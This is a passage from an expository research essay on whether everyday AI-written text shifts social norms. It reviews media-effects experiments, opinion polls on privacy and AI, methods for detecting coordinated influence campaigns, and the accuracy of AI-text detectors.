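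Both studies assume that places with and without the new medium would otherwise have changed in parallel. A long argument about *16 and Pregnant*, an American MTV reality show that followed pregnant teenagers, illustrates how much depends on this assumption. Kearney and Levine (2016) estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent. Because it began everywhere at the same time, they compared areas where they expected many viewers with areas where they expected few.

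Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner reproduced every one of these results but rejected the conclusion, because they thought births in the two kinds of area were not on parallel paths. Their paper, *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, presents the case as a warning about any change that happens everywhere at once. They also disputed a supporting result about Google searches and tweets, reporting in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* that the link between the show and this online activity was insignificant or negative once they included periods without new episodes. Kearney and Levine stood by their finding in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*.

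AI-written text is more like the MTV show than Globo's signal, because it became available in most places at nearly the same time. A researcher could compare cities where people read a lot of it with cities where they read little, but the first group would probably also have more technology firms, online shopping and stolen parcels, any of which could change attitudes to cameras.

### Ordinary radio in Burkina Faso

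Random assignment removes that problem, and one large experiment that used it had the opposite result from Brazil's. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) identified about 1,600 rural women in Burkina Faso whose households had no radio and assigned half of them to receive one. The local stations had no agenda on family size and broadcast music, news, debates, phone-ins and some health programmes.

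About a year and a half later, the women assigned a radio were 4.6 percentage points less likely to be using modern contraception than the others, a reduction of 14 percent. They wanted as many children as before and didn't believe more false rumours about contraceptives. The gap was widest, at 8.7 points, among women who at the start wanted no more children but weren't using contraception.

Glennerster and colleagues suspect that the radio made local opinion harder to ignore. About two-thirds of women in the area didn't use contraception, and phone-ins and debates took up 17 percent of peak listening time. Station managers recalled callers who condemned family planning. If people conform to what is usual among those they hear from, that would also explain the results in Brazil and India, where the programmes came from cities with smaller families and different views about women.

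That explanation is a conjecture, and the main result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The programmes also weren't entirely free of argument, since a caller who condemns contraception is making one. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that media exposure moves people towards whatever is new. AI models learn from text that mostly reflects common practice. If readers respond as these women did, the camera stories would most influence people whose surroundings are unusual, such as tenants in a building that has always refused cameras, and would have little effect in buildings that already have them.

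In a separate set of areas, stations ran an intensive family planning campaign for two and a half years. There, receiving a radio raised contraceptive use by 5.3 points, a larger effect than that of ordinary programming and in the opposite direction. The campaign worked mainly by correcting false beliefs about side effects, and it didn't change how many children women wanted either.

### How a norm can change while opinions stay the same

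The women in Burkina Faso behaved differently but wanted the same things. Paluck found a similar split in the Rwandan radio experiment, and her account of what people did is more informative than the survey answers. Participants met monthly and listened together to four 20-minute episodes of either the reconciliation drama or the health drama.

The scriptwriters had characters such as a wise man teach other characters explicit lessons, including that mass violence develops gradually from small acts and that bystanders share responsibility for it. People who heard the reconciliation drama were no more likely to hold either belief than people who heard the health drama. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences, as characters in the reconciliation drama did.

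At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes, and asked the group to decide how to share them. Two researchers discreetly wrote down what people said. In the health communities, someone typically proposed handing the stereo to a local official and the others agreed. The researchers counted one dissenting opinion across the six health communities and seven across the six reconciliation communities. These numbers are tiny, but the participants thought the discussion was off the record, so they had less reason to please the researchers.

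The audience apparently learned more from what the characters did than from what they taught. That supports the worry about ambient content, since the parcel story contains behaviour but no lesson. But Paluck offers another explanation. The beliefs concerned violence that the participants had lived through, and people read fiction more critically when it overlaps with their own lives. If so, a tenant who has lived with a hallway camera for ten years would be harder to influence than one who never has.

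In *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, Tankard and Paluck say that people infer norms from how individuals behave, summaries of what a group does, and signals from institutions. A neighbour's post about the camera is evidence of how individuals behave, and a landlord's notice is a signal from an institution. A chatbot's answer about what tenants usually think of cameras may carry more weight than a story about one fictional tenant, because the answer appears to summarise the whole group.

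People who believe that something is common may come to think it acceptable. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, told participants how common or uncommon various behaviours were. Across six studies with 2,671 people, this information changed how much participants thought others approved of the behaviour and how moral they considered it themselves. The second result suggests that personal attitudes can change along with perceived norms, which didn't happen in Rwanda. But these participants were told directly how common the behaviour was, whereas someone who reads the parcel story has to infer that hallway cameras are common, and may not do so.

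### How many people it takes to change a convention

A perceived norm can also change suddenly if enough people act against it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

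The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the players, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with a larger minority, most players switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate changed the outcome.

Centola and colleagues emphasise that the threshold isn't always twenty-five percent. It depends, for example, on how many past rounds people take into account. Players also had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. A tenant, by contrast, may have strong reasons to dislike cameras, and she loses nothing by disagreeing with a neighbour unless the neighbour makes it unpleasant.

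On a forum with 50 regular posters, 17 fake accounts would make up a quarter of the total. The experiment is therefore relevant to the synthetic consensus that a swarm of such accounts might create, and Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's commenters as a possible application. It is much less informative about published stories. Players changed because they kept meeting people they had to coordinate with, whereas readers don't have to coordinate with a story's characters.

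AI agents can form conventions among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a similar naming game, with each group running on a single model. Each group settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference, because small differences in how the agents responded to early successes and failures grew as they played. Critics suggested that the models might be repeating material from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answered that this explanation overlooks the preferences that emerged in the groups and the small minorities that overturned established names.

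Ashery and colleagues don't treat the agents as stand-ins for people, so their results aren't evidence about tenants. The results do suggest that auditing one model at a time could miss a leaning that appears only when agents write to one another.

### Absorption, repetition and AI labels

Psychologists call a reader's absorption in a story "transportation". In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterwards fitted the story, including their beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made no difference, so readers may not discount the parcel story because its tenants are invented. But readers who become absorbed may differ from others to begin with, and a story about a missing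 parcel holds attention less well than one about a murder.

Fiction's influence on beliefs can grow over time. In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that false statements in a story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading. Readers may have remembered the statements but forgotten where they came from. Shrum uses the same kind of forgetting to explain why heavy television viewers overestimate crime.

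Paluck's listeners were clearly absorbed. They shouted encouragement to one of the lovers and cried out when a character was beaten. In several communities, people nicknamed pretty girls after the heroine and people accused of killing after the villain. An article that someone skims for a recipe is unlikely to absorb them this much.

Repetition might make up for weak stories. In 2021, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber tested the illusory truth effect by showing people trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising roughly logarithmically, with the largest increase at the second encounter and smaller ones after that. If camera stories worked the same way, going from 100 stories to 1,000 would add only as much as going from 10 to 100.

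Stories seem to be less persuasive when readers know that AI wrote them. In experiments that Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu published in 2024, readers who saw an AI label on a story were less absorbed, mentally argued with it more and were less likely to adopt beliefs consistent with it. This protects only readers who see such a label, and none of the self-published novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study disclosed any AI writing. A sceptical reader may also doubt the plot, finding the quarrel over the parcel contrived, without thinking about the camera.

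These experiments mostly measured beliefs about a story's subject. The most direct test for ambient content would be to compare two versions of an AI-written story that differ only in a background detail, asking readers about that detail later without drawing attention to it.

### What the soap operas had that most AI text lacks

The novelas were very different from filler text. A typical one drew 60 to 80 million viewers. According to La Ferrara and colleagues' draft, an episode cost around $125,000, about 15 times what the Mexican producer Televisa spent. Globo set the stories in places viewers recognised, and the characters celebrated public holidays on the same days as the audience.

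The resemblance between the characters and the audience is the best supported of these features. The novelas reduced births more among women within four years of the age of a leading female character that year. A general trend towards smaller families can't easily explain this, because the characters' ages went up and down from year to year. AI-written stories might resemble their audience even more closely than television does, since a model can set a story in the reader's city and give the heroine the reader's age and job, which no national broadcaster could do for everyone.

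A shared audience may matter as much, though the evidence is thinner. Everyone in Brazil knew that everyone else watched the evening novela. Paluck points out that people who listen to the radio alone learn about an idea, while people in a group also learn that the others have heard it. All her participants listened in groups, so her experiment can't show whether solitary listening would have worked. Arias's small experiment in Mexico compared the two and detected an effect only when people listened publicly. Most AI text would lack this kind of audience. Two neighbours may each read a hundred camera stories with none in common, and neither would have reason to think the other had read them. The most successful Chinese AI dramas would come much closer to having such an audience.

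The effects also seem to depend on how much the story differs from the viewer's surroundings. Childless heroines were a novelty in towns where most women had several children, and cable television showed city life to Indian villagers. In Burkina Faso, much of the talk listeners heard came from their own community, and their views moved towards those of their neighbours. Stories about hallway cameras would have little effect on people who already walk past several every day.

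Explicit argument seems to matter least. The novelas contained no advice to have fewer children, and in Rwanda the characters' lectures had less effect than their example. So it is reasonable to think that stories without arguments can change norms, but the evidence comes from stories that people followed closely, talked about and knew others were following. AI-written novels and dramas with large audiences are much more likely to change norms than the far more numerous AI-written pages that hardly anyone remembers.

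A serial-fiction app could test how much the shared audience matters. It could give some readers a version of a serial in which a hallway camera solves problems and give others a version without the camera. It could then tell half of each group that many people in their city are following the serial too. If the camera changed readers' estimates of what their neighbours accept only when they had been told that others were reading, a thousand separate stories would probably change norms less than one popular series.

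## How attitudes to privacy, monitoring and AI have moved

If everyday AI text were already making people more comfortable with cameras or with AI, their survey answers should be moving that way. Pollsters mostly track opinion with repeated cross-sections, asking a new sample of people the same question each time. This shows how a population's answers change, but not which people changed their minds or why. Most of the useful survey series come from the United States.

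### Privacy

In 2019, nearly 80 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they were somewhat or very concerned about how companies used their personal data (Abril, 2019, *Americans to Companies*). Four years later the figure was 81 percent (9to5Mac, 2023). Attitudes could still have drifted slowly, because even a large shift from very concerned to somewhat concerned would leave the total unchanged.

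Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* found that the share of Americans worried about the government's use of data rose from 64 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from Republicans, whose figure rose from 63 to 77 percent while Democrats' stayed level. The president was a Republican in 2019 and a Democrat in 2023, so many people probably just trusted the government less once the other party was running it. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026) reports that 74 percent worry about personal data in government hands, after a year in which federal agencies pressed states for their residents' records. That figure comes from a different pollster, so it can't show whether worry has risen since 2023.

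People can be concerned about privacy and also resigned, feeling there is no point in objecting. In 2015, Joseph Turow and colleagues found that 58 percent of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had accepted that they had little. In Pew's 2019 survey, 81 percent felt they had little or no control over the data companies collected. That share had fallen slightly by 2023, although more people said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data (67 percent, up from 59). Resignation was therefore common long before AI text was, and by Pew's measure of control it hadn't grown by 2023.

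People also give away data more readily than their stated views on privacy suggest, a gap that researchers call the privacy paradox. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) found in an experiment that MIT students became much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered pizza. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71 percent of adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3 percent expected it to make it more secure. Yet 35 percent had a smart speaker at home, and 18 percent had a doorbell with AI features. Some owners may simply find the devices worth the risk. Others may be resigned, believing that companies already know everything about them and that another device makes little difference.

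Stories about cameras might change what people put up with without changing how concerned they say they are. Pollsters wouldn't detect this with a broad question about companies and data. They would need to ask about a particular practice, such as a landlord's camera in a hallway, and to have started asking before AI text became common.

### Monitoring

Whether people accept monitoring depends heavily on who is watching and why. *Americans want privacy at home* describes a 2016 Pew study that asked 461 adults whether they would accept various trade-offs. Fifty-four percent found it acceptable for an employer to install cameras with facial recognition after thefts at the office. Only 27 percent accepted a cheap thermostat that saves energy but reports people's movements around the house. The landlord's hallway camera falls somewhere between the two, because it records people where they live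 but the reason for it is much like the employer's.

No long-running survey series tracks attitudes to home cameras. According to *Views of data privacy risks, personal data and digital privacy laws*, a chapter of Pew's 2023 privacy report, roughly three-quarters of Americans considered it acceptable for police investigating a crime to obtain footage from people's home cameras. If that share has grown, stories are only one possible cause. Cameras have also become cheap, and people who order more parcels have more to lose from thieves.

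Two Pew Research Center surveys allow a rough comparison of how parents monitor their teenagers. In the first, from 2014 and 2015, 48 percent of parents said they had looked through their teenager's call records or messages, and 16 percent had used a phone to track the teenager's location. In a later survey, half of parents said they had looked through their teenager's phone. The questions differ a little, but the results show no sign of a large change in phone checking. Location sharing has become much easier since then, so more families may do it simply because their phones offer it.

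Attitudes to state surveillance have the longest record, and single events have shaped them most. In 1997, about 30 percent of Americans told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The share was 55 percent just after the attacks of September 2001 and had fallen to 40 percent by 2011.

Pew also asked whether the government's anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country. In 2010, "not far enough" led by 47 percent to 32. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the next month "too far" led by 47 to 35. In September 2014, after the Islamic State group had seized much of Iraq, "not far enough" led again, by 50 to 35. Swings this large would make a drift of one point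 a year very hard to detect.

One comparison over ten years does suggest a lasting growth in resistance to state surveillance. In polls by the Associated Press and NORC, Americans favoured letting the government read emails between people outside the country without a warrant by 47 percent to 30 in 2011, but opposed it by 46 to 27 in 2021. Snowden's disclosures and the fading memory of the 2001 attacks could both have contributed. In June 2026, YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* found that 62 percent thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect their customers' privacy than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20 percent thought the opposite.

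### Crime drama and views of the police

Television detectives kept solving cases with camera footage and phone records throughout those years, so crime drama is the nearest thing to a precedent for the parcel story. *Fear, Authority, and Justice* (Holbert, Shah and Kwak, 2004) used two American mail surveys, with 3,388 respondents in 1999 and 3,122 in 2000. It distinguished viewers of crime dramas (*NYPD Blue* and *Law & Order*) from viewers of police reality shows (*Cops* and *America's Most Wanted*) and television news.

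People who watched more crime drama were more likely to support the death penalty. Watching police reality shows was associated with support for the death penalty, support for having a gun in every home, and owning a handgun. Some of these links were indirect, through fear of crime and the belief that police should use "whatever force is necessary". Police departments that took part in the reality shows had full editorial control over what aired, so part of this material was closer to deliberate influence than to ordinary entertainment.

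The surveys can't show that the programmes changed anyone's attitudes. The researchers controlled for the fact that viewers of the reality shows were younger, poorer, less educated and more often male than other people, but people who already admired the police may have chosen to watch the shows. In 2015, Kathleen Donovan and Charles Klahm found a similar association for crime drama, whose viewers were more likely to believe that police use force only when necessary. *Cultivation Theory* notes that many scholars have claimed that crime programmes lead viewers to excuse racial profiling and excessive force, but that very few have tested the claim. None of this work measured attitudes to surveillance itself, so it is still unknown, even for television, whether fictional cameras make real ones more acceptable.

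### Pew's series on AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent. The table shows the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited, along with the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

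| Age | Concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

Almost all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's launch. That was too sudden for slow drift and too early for AI-written pages to be a likely cause. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that only about 5 percent of web pages contained AI text by then. Over the next three years that share rose to nearly a quarter, while overall concern stayed at the same level.

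The national figure is flat, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30, and a majority of them are now mainly concerned for the first time. Concern has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The age groups are now closer together than in 2023, which looks a little like Gerbner's mainstreaming, but these figures don't separate heavy readers of AI text from other people.

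Americans are unusually worried about AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi surveyed 25 countries for *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 percent of respondents were mainly concerned, 16 percent were mainly excited and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 19 percent of Indians and 16 percent of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

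In many of these countries, people who were online almost constantly were less concerned about AI than people who were online less often. In Greece, 20 percent of the first group were mainly concerned, compared with 52 percent of the second. Age explains this pattern at least as well as the possibility that reading AI text makes people fonder of AI. Among Greeks under 35, 18 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 59 percent of those aged 50 and over, and younger people generally spend more time online. Young Americans, who use AI more than older Americans, have become less favorable toward it.

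### News, science fiction and views of AI

News coverage is a plausible cause of the growth in concern. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults about AI and the coming presidential election. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of how often people followed AI news, their odds of worrying that AI would spread misinformation were 28 percent higher. Whether people had used AI tools made no significant difference. However, people who already worry about AI may look for more news about it.

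Other surveys had different results. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who saw more information about AI in the media supported AI more strongly, especially if they felt angry or not very hopeful about it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveying the same Dutch people several times in 2023 and linking their answers to 2,056 articles about ChatGPT in Dutch news outlets. Exposure to this coverage had no effect on what people thought ChatGPT would do to society. The study lasted only ten months, but those months included much of the period when American concern jumped.

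*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health and found that their tone was generally positive and became more so between 2022 and 2024. Leading American newspapers were more sceptical, according to a study led by Lilla Vicsek and summarised in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future* (2026). But theGeek's *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI’s Future* adds that those newspapers rarely discussed job losses, so the fear of losing work must have come partly from elsewhere.

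Findings on fiction and attitudes to AI are mixed. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter linked watching science fiction with reservations about robotics, whereas in 2022 Paul Brewer and colleagues linked it with support for AI. Even a frightening story can make people more enthusiastic about the technology it warns against. The film scholar David Kirby has argued that *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film, did this for virtual reality.

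Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) brought this work back to Gerbner's theory in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. They examined how exposure to AI in news and in entertainment relates to what people expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They separated first-order estimates of how AI will develop from second-order outlooks, and described news and entertainment as following "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". If that is right, a thriller could make viewers more afraid of AGI without changing their estimate of when it will arrive. But AI is the subject of these films and reports rather than part of the background, so even firm causal evidence about them wouldn't show how the parcel story affects attitudes.

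### The backlash against AI content

AI text can also affect attitudes to AI by annoying people. The usual insult is "slop", which Cambridge Dictionary now defines as very low-quality internet content, especially when AI created it. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025, and assigned each to one or more themes.

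The largest theme, with 305 items, was defects in the content, such as merged bodies, incoherent plots, invented facts and cruelty to animals. Some users rejected content just because AI had made it. Another 110 items were complaints about platforms that kept pushing this material at users, and 103 were about resistance, such as reporting posts, filtering them or leaving the platform. Users often felt that these efforts achieved nothing.

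Another 80 items expressed enjoyment, including guilty pleasure. One AI-made video, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one, had 186.5 million views. Because Li and Banks searched for an insult on forums devoted partly to collecting AI failures, their sample can't show how common the resentment is. They also chose mainly forums about images and video. Readers can't resent a competent story for being AI-written if they don't recognise that it is, so the content most likely to cause a backlash may be quite different from that most likely to cause slow drift.

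### Why wariness grew while AI text spread

AI-generated text has become common, and models tend to describe AI favorably, but people haven't come to like AI more. This has several possible explanations, some much easier to test than others.

Expected job losses fit the age pattern best. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30, 8 among those aged 30 to 49, 5 among those aged 65 and over, and 3 among those aged 50 to 64. The changes in concern about AI follow the same order, at plus 16, plus 4, zero and minus 9. Four groups would fall in the same order by chance once in 24 times, though a general gloom about AI could also have affected both answers. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports that fear of losing work to AI in Europe is also highest among younger, poorer and less educated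 workers. But jobs can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI even as slightly more of them expected job losses. Researchers could test the idea by following the same people over time and checking whether those who grow more pessimistic about work later grow more concerned about AI in general.

Resentment of slop could have contributed to the recent rise among young adults, who saw AI video spread through their feeds in 2025. It can't explain much of the jump in 2023, which came before most of that video existed. This is fairly easy to test. An experimenter could use a browser extension to hide recognisable AI content from half of the participants for a few months, then ask all of them how they feel about AI. If slop causes resentment, the half who saw less of it should be less wary.

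People may also be getting used to AI while liking it less. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected it to do good. The privacy surveys show the same combination of use and unease. Zhou and colleagues also cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which Americans came to see AI as warmer and more competent over time, so someone can find a chatbot pleasant and still dislike AI's effect on the country. If people are getting used to AI while liking it less, everyday AI content might have changed what they think others accept without changing their own attitudes, as the Supreme Court's marriage ruling did. Pew's question covers only the respondent's own feelings.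 Pollsters could test this explanation by also asking how many people in the respondent's town would mind an AI system that watched the street.

The hardest possibility to test is that AI text has made people less wary than they would otherwise be. Fears about jobs alone might have left 55 percent of Americans mainly concerned, with favourable AI text lowering the figure to 52. Those fears might instead have left 50 percent concerned, with AI text adding two points. Pew would have published 52 percent in both cases. Only a comparison between people or places that received different amounts of AI text could show which had happened.

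The puzzle also assumes that favourable descriptions of AI produce favourable feelings. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models asked to recommend careers and fields of study often put AI first. That may encourage a student, but a 50-year-old bookkeeper may conclude that the opportunities will go to other people. An experiment could give students and older workers the same AI-written career advice, then ask how promising they think AI is and how much they worry about it. If both ratings rose, models could be promoting AI and adding to the wariness at the same time.

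## Whether hidden campaigns can be detected

Polls can show that opinion has moved, but not whether anyone was trying to move it. Investigators have to examine the accounts behind the content to find that out. Ambient content makes this harder because each item looks harmless by itself. A moderator who reads a tenant's post about a hallway camera that helped find a missing cat has no reason to remove it, even if the same operator runs that account and forty others in the building.

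### Scoring accounts one at a time

Early methods looked for bots, which are accounts run by software. A program trains on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans, then scores other accounts on features such as how often they post and how many followers they have.

Bot detection can catch crude automation, but many campaigns employ people. The Chinese government's commenters were mostly civil servants, and Amazon's ambassadors worked in its warehouses. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), by Diogo Pacheco and colleagues, examines influence campaigns on subjects from the Hong Kong protests to cryptocurrencies. In two of three cases, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans. Automation isn't evidence of deception, since software also runs accounts that post weather warnings and train times.

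### Linking accounts that behave alike

Pacheco and colleagues look for hidden campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. They record one kind of behaviour, such as which links each account shared, and calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. They then connect the most similar pairs and look for tightly connected groups. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that the approach assumes genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another online.

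Rare links have to count for more than popular ones. Suppose that 1,000 accounts post about housing in a city, and 500 of them have shared the same newspaper article about parcel theft. Accounts A, B and C have each shared that article once, along with two obscure pages that only four accounts have shared. A and B have one obscure page in common, while C's two are different. A common formula gives each link the weight

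weight = ln(1 + number of accounts ÷ number that shared the link)

The article's weight is ln(1 + 1,000 ÷ 500), or 1.10, and each obscure page's weight is ln(1 + 1,000 ÷ 4), or 5.53. When nobody has shared a link more than once, the similarity of two accounts is

similarity = sum of squared weights of the links they have in common ÷ √(sum for all the first account's links × sum for all the second's)

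The score for A and B is (1.10² + 5.53²) ÷ (1.10² + 5.53² + 5.53²), or 0.51. For A and C, who have only the newspaper article in common, it is 0.02. If every link had counted equally, A and C would have scored 0.33 only because both had read the news.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies this kind of formula to reposts, hashtags, links, wording and images from more than 49,000 accounts. The researchers kept only the strongest 0.001% of connections, then examined each remaining group by hand.

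Even a weighted score can mislead, because very active accounts overlap by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) calculates how similar two accounts would look if they picked hashtags at random, in proportion to each hashtag's popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, the typical similarity was about 0.2 for accounts that had used ten hashtags each and above 0.9 for those that had used 500 each.

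The researchers compared each real pair with 100,000 simulated pairs that were equally active but chose at random. Two of the real pairs had a similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, fewer than 1 percent of the simulated pairs were as similar, which makes coordination likely. For the more active pair, more than 90 percent were as similar, so its score is not evidence of coordination.

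### Tests on known campaigns

Twitter used to publish the posts of networks it had removed, which gave researchers known campaigns to test their methods on. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) examined 33 campaigns in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. They linked two accounts that had posted the same message within a minute of each other, or had reposted the same messages within a minute at least ten times. On average, this method identified 74 percent of a campaign's accounts. It identified more than 80 percent of the accounts in the Internet Research Agency's American operation and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of similarly active users in the United States.

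Genuine movements can also coordinate, so the researchers examined a German campaign in which ordinary users and influencers encouraged people to get vaccinated. Its participants posted matching messages about as rarely as randomly chosen users did.

Schoch and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives of hired staff. People paid to post usually care less about the cause than their employer does, so they save effort by copying messages or posting from several accounts at once. They also tend to work office hours, when ordinary users are less active. The 74 percent figure is therefore less reassuring for AI-run campaigns, because a model can keep generating new posts instead of copying old ones.

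The test may also have been partly circular. If Twitter found these campaigns by looking for matching messages, campaigns without them would be missing from the data. Schoch and colleagues could check this against one South Korean campaign, because the names of its accounts came from secret service agents' laptops.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations, with very uneven results. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one; guessing would score 50 percent. The best version averaged about 75 percent. It was nearly perfect for operations from Venezuela and Cuba but scored only 34 percent for one Iranian operation, meaning it usually ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious.

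These scores also leave out about half of the campaign accounts, which used too few hashtags, links or reposts for the researchers to compare. This is a serious gap for ambient content, because a fake tenant who writes about her cat and her heating may never use a hashtag or share a link.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) extended the approach to X, Facebook and Telegram in the months before the 2024 American election. Links look the same on every platform, so the researchers could use them to match a Telegram channel with an account on X. About 1 percent of the Telegram channels they studied had posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media. They also searched each platform for accounts with very similar posts. Hardly any accounts turned up in both this search and the one based on links. The overlap was 1.3 percent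 on Telegram, 0.5 percent on X and zero on Facebook. An investigator who looks for only one kind of behaviour could therefore miss most of the accounts that a search for the other would find.

Finding coordination doesn't establish that anyone is hiding it. All 16 Facebook accounts that Cinus and colleagues identified by their similar posts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), viral trends and shared identities can also make people act alike. In the TikTok study *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), the researchers suspect that a significant proportion of their matches were organic.

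### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate method raises mostly false alarms if coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to hidden campaigns. A method that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will correctly flag 4,750 accounts and wrongly flag 9,950, so only about a third of its flags will be correct. The table shows how this share changes with the method's false-alarm rate and the number of coordinated accounts.

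| Coordinated accounts in a million | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| 500 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 5% |

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent, both checks will flag about 4,510 campaign accounts and only 100 others. But the mistakes are probably related. Members of a tenants' union may share the same links, use the same slogans and post on the same evening because of a meeting, so every check that looks for similar posts could flag them. Comparing the accounts' payment records or login details would be a better second check than comparing their hashtags.

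### How AI-text detectors work

AI-text detectors instead check whether a model wrote a text. Many are classifiers. Their developers collect human writing from before 2022, when hardly any text was AI-written, and have models produce matching texts. The classifier learns to tell the two apart and gives each new text a score, and the developer sets the score at which a text counts as AI-written. Some other detectors measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. General-purpose models can now also do this job when asked who wrote a text.

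The best detectors now identify fully AI-written text very accurately. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models and detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97 percent of the fully AI-written documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. Human writing that AI has rewritten or polished is harder to recognise. The best models identified about four in five such texts in a smaller sample.

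Detectors' accuracy can also drop suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts, and trained detectors only on each company's earlier models. The detectors still caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites by most new models, but only 27 percent of those by GPT-5 and 4 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors together, one trained on each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts.

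Commercial detectors have had the same problem. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram recognised AI in only 34 percent of the abstracts the model had rewritten. Pangram reported catching 99.5 percent of the model's text at the time. The figures may differ because Pangram tested different kinds of writing. After an update in May, Pangram did much better on Ren and colleagues' test.

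### Totals and single verdicts

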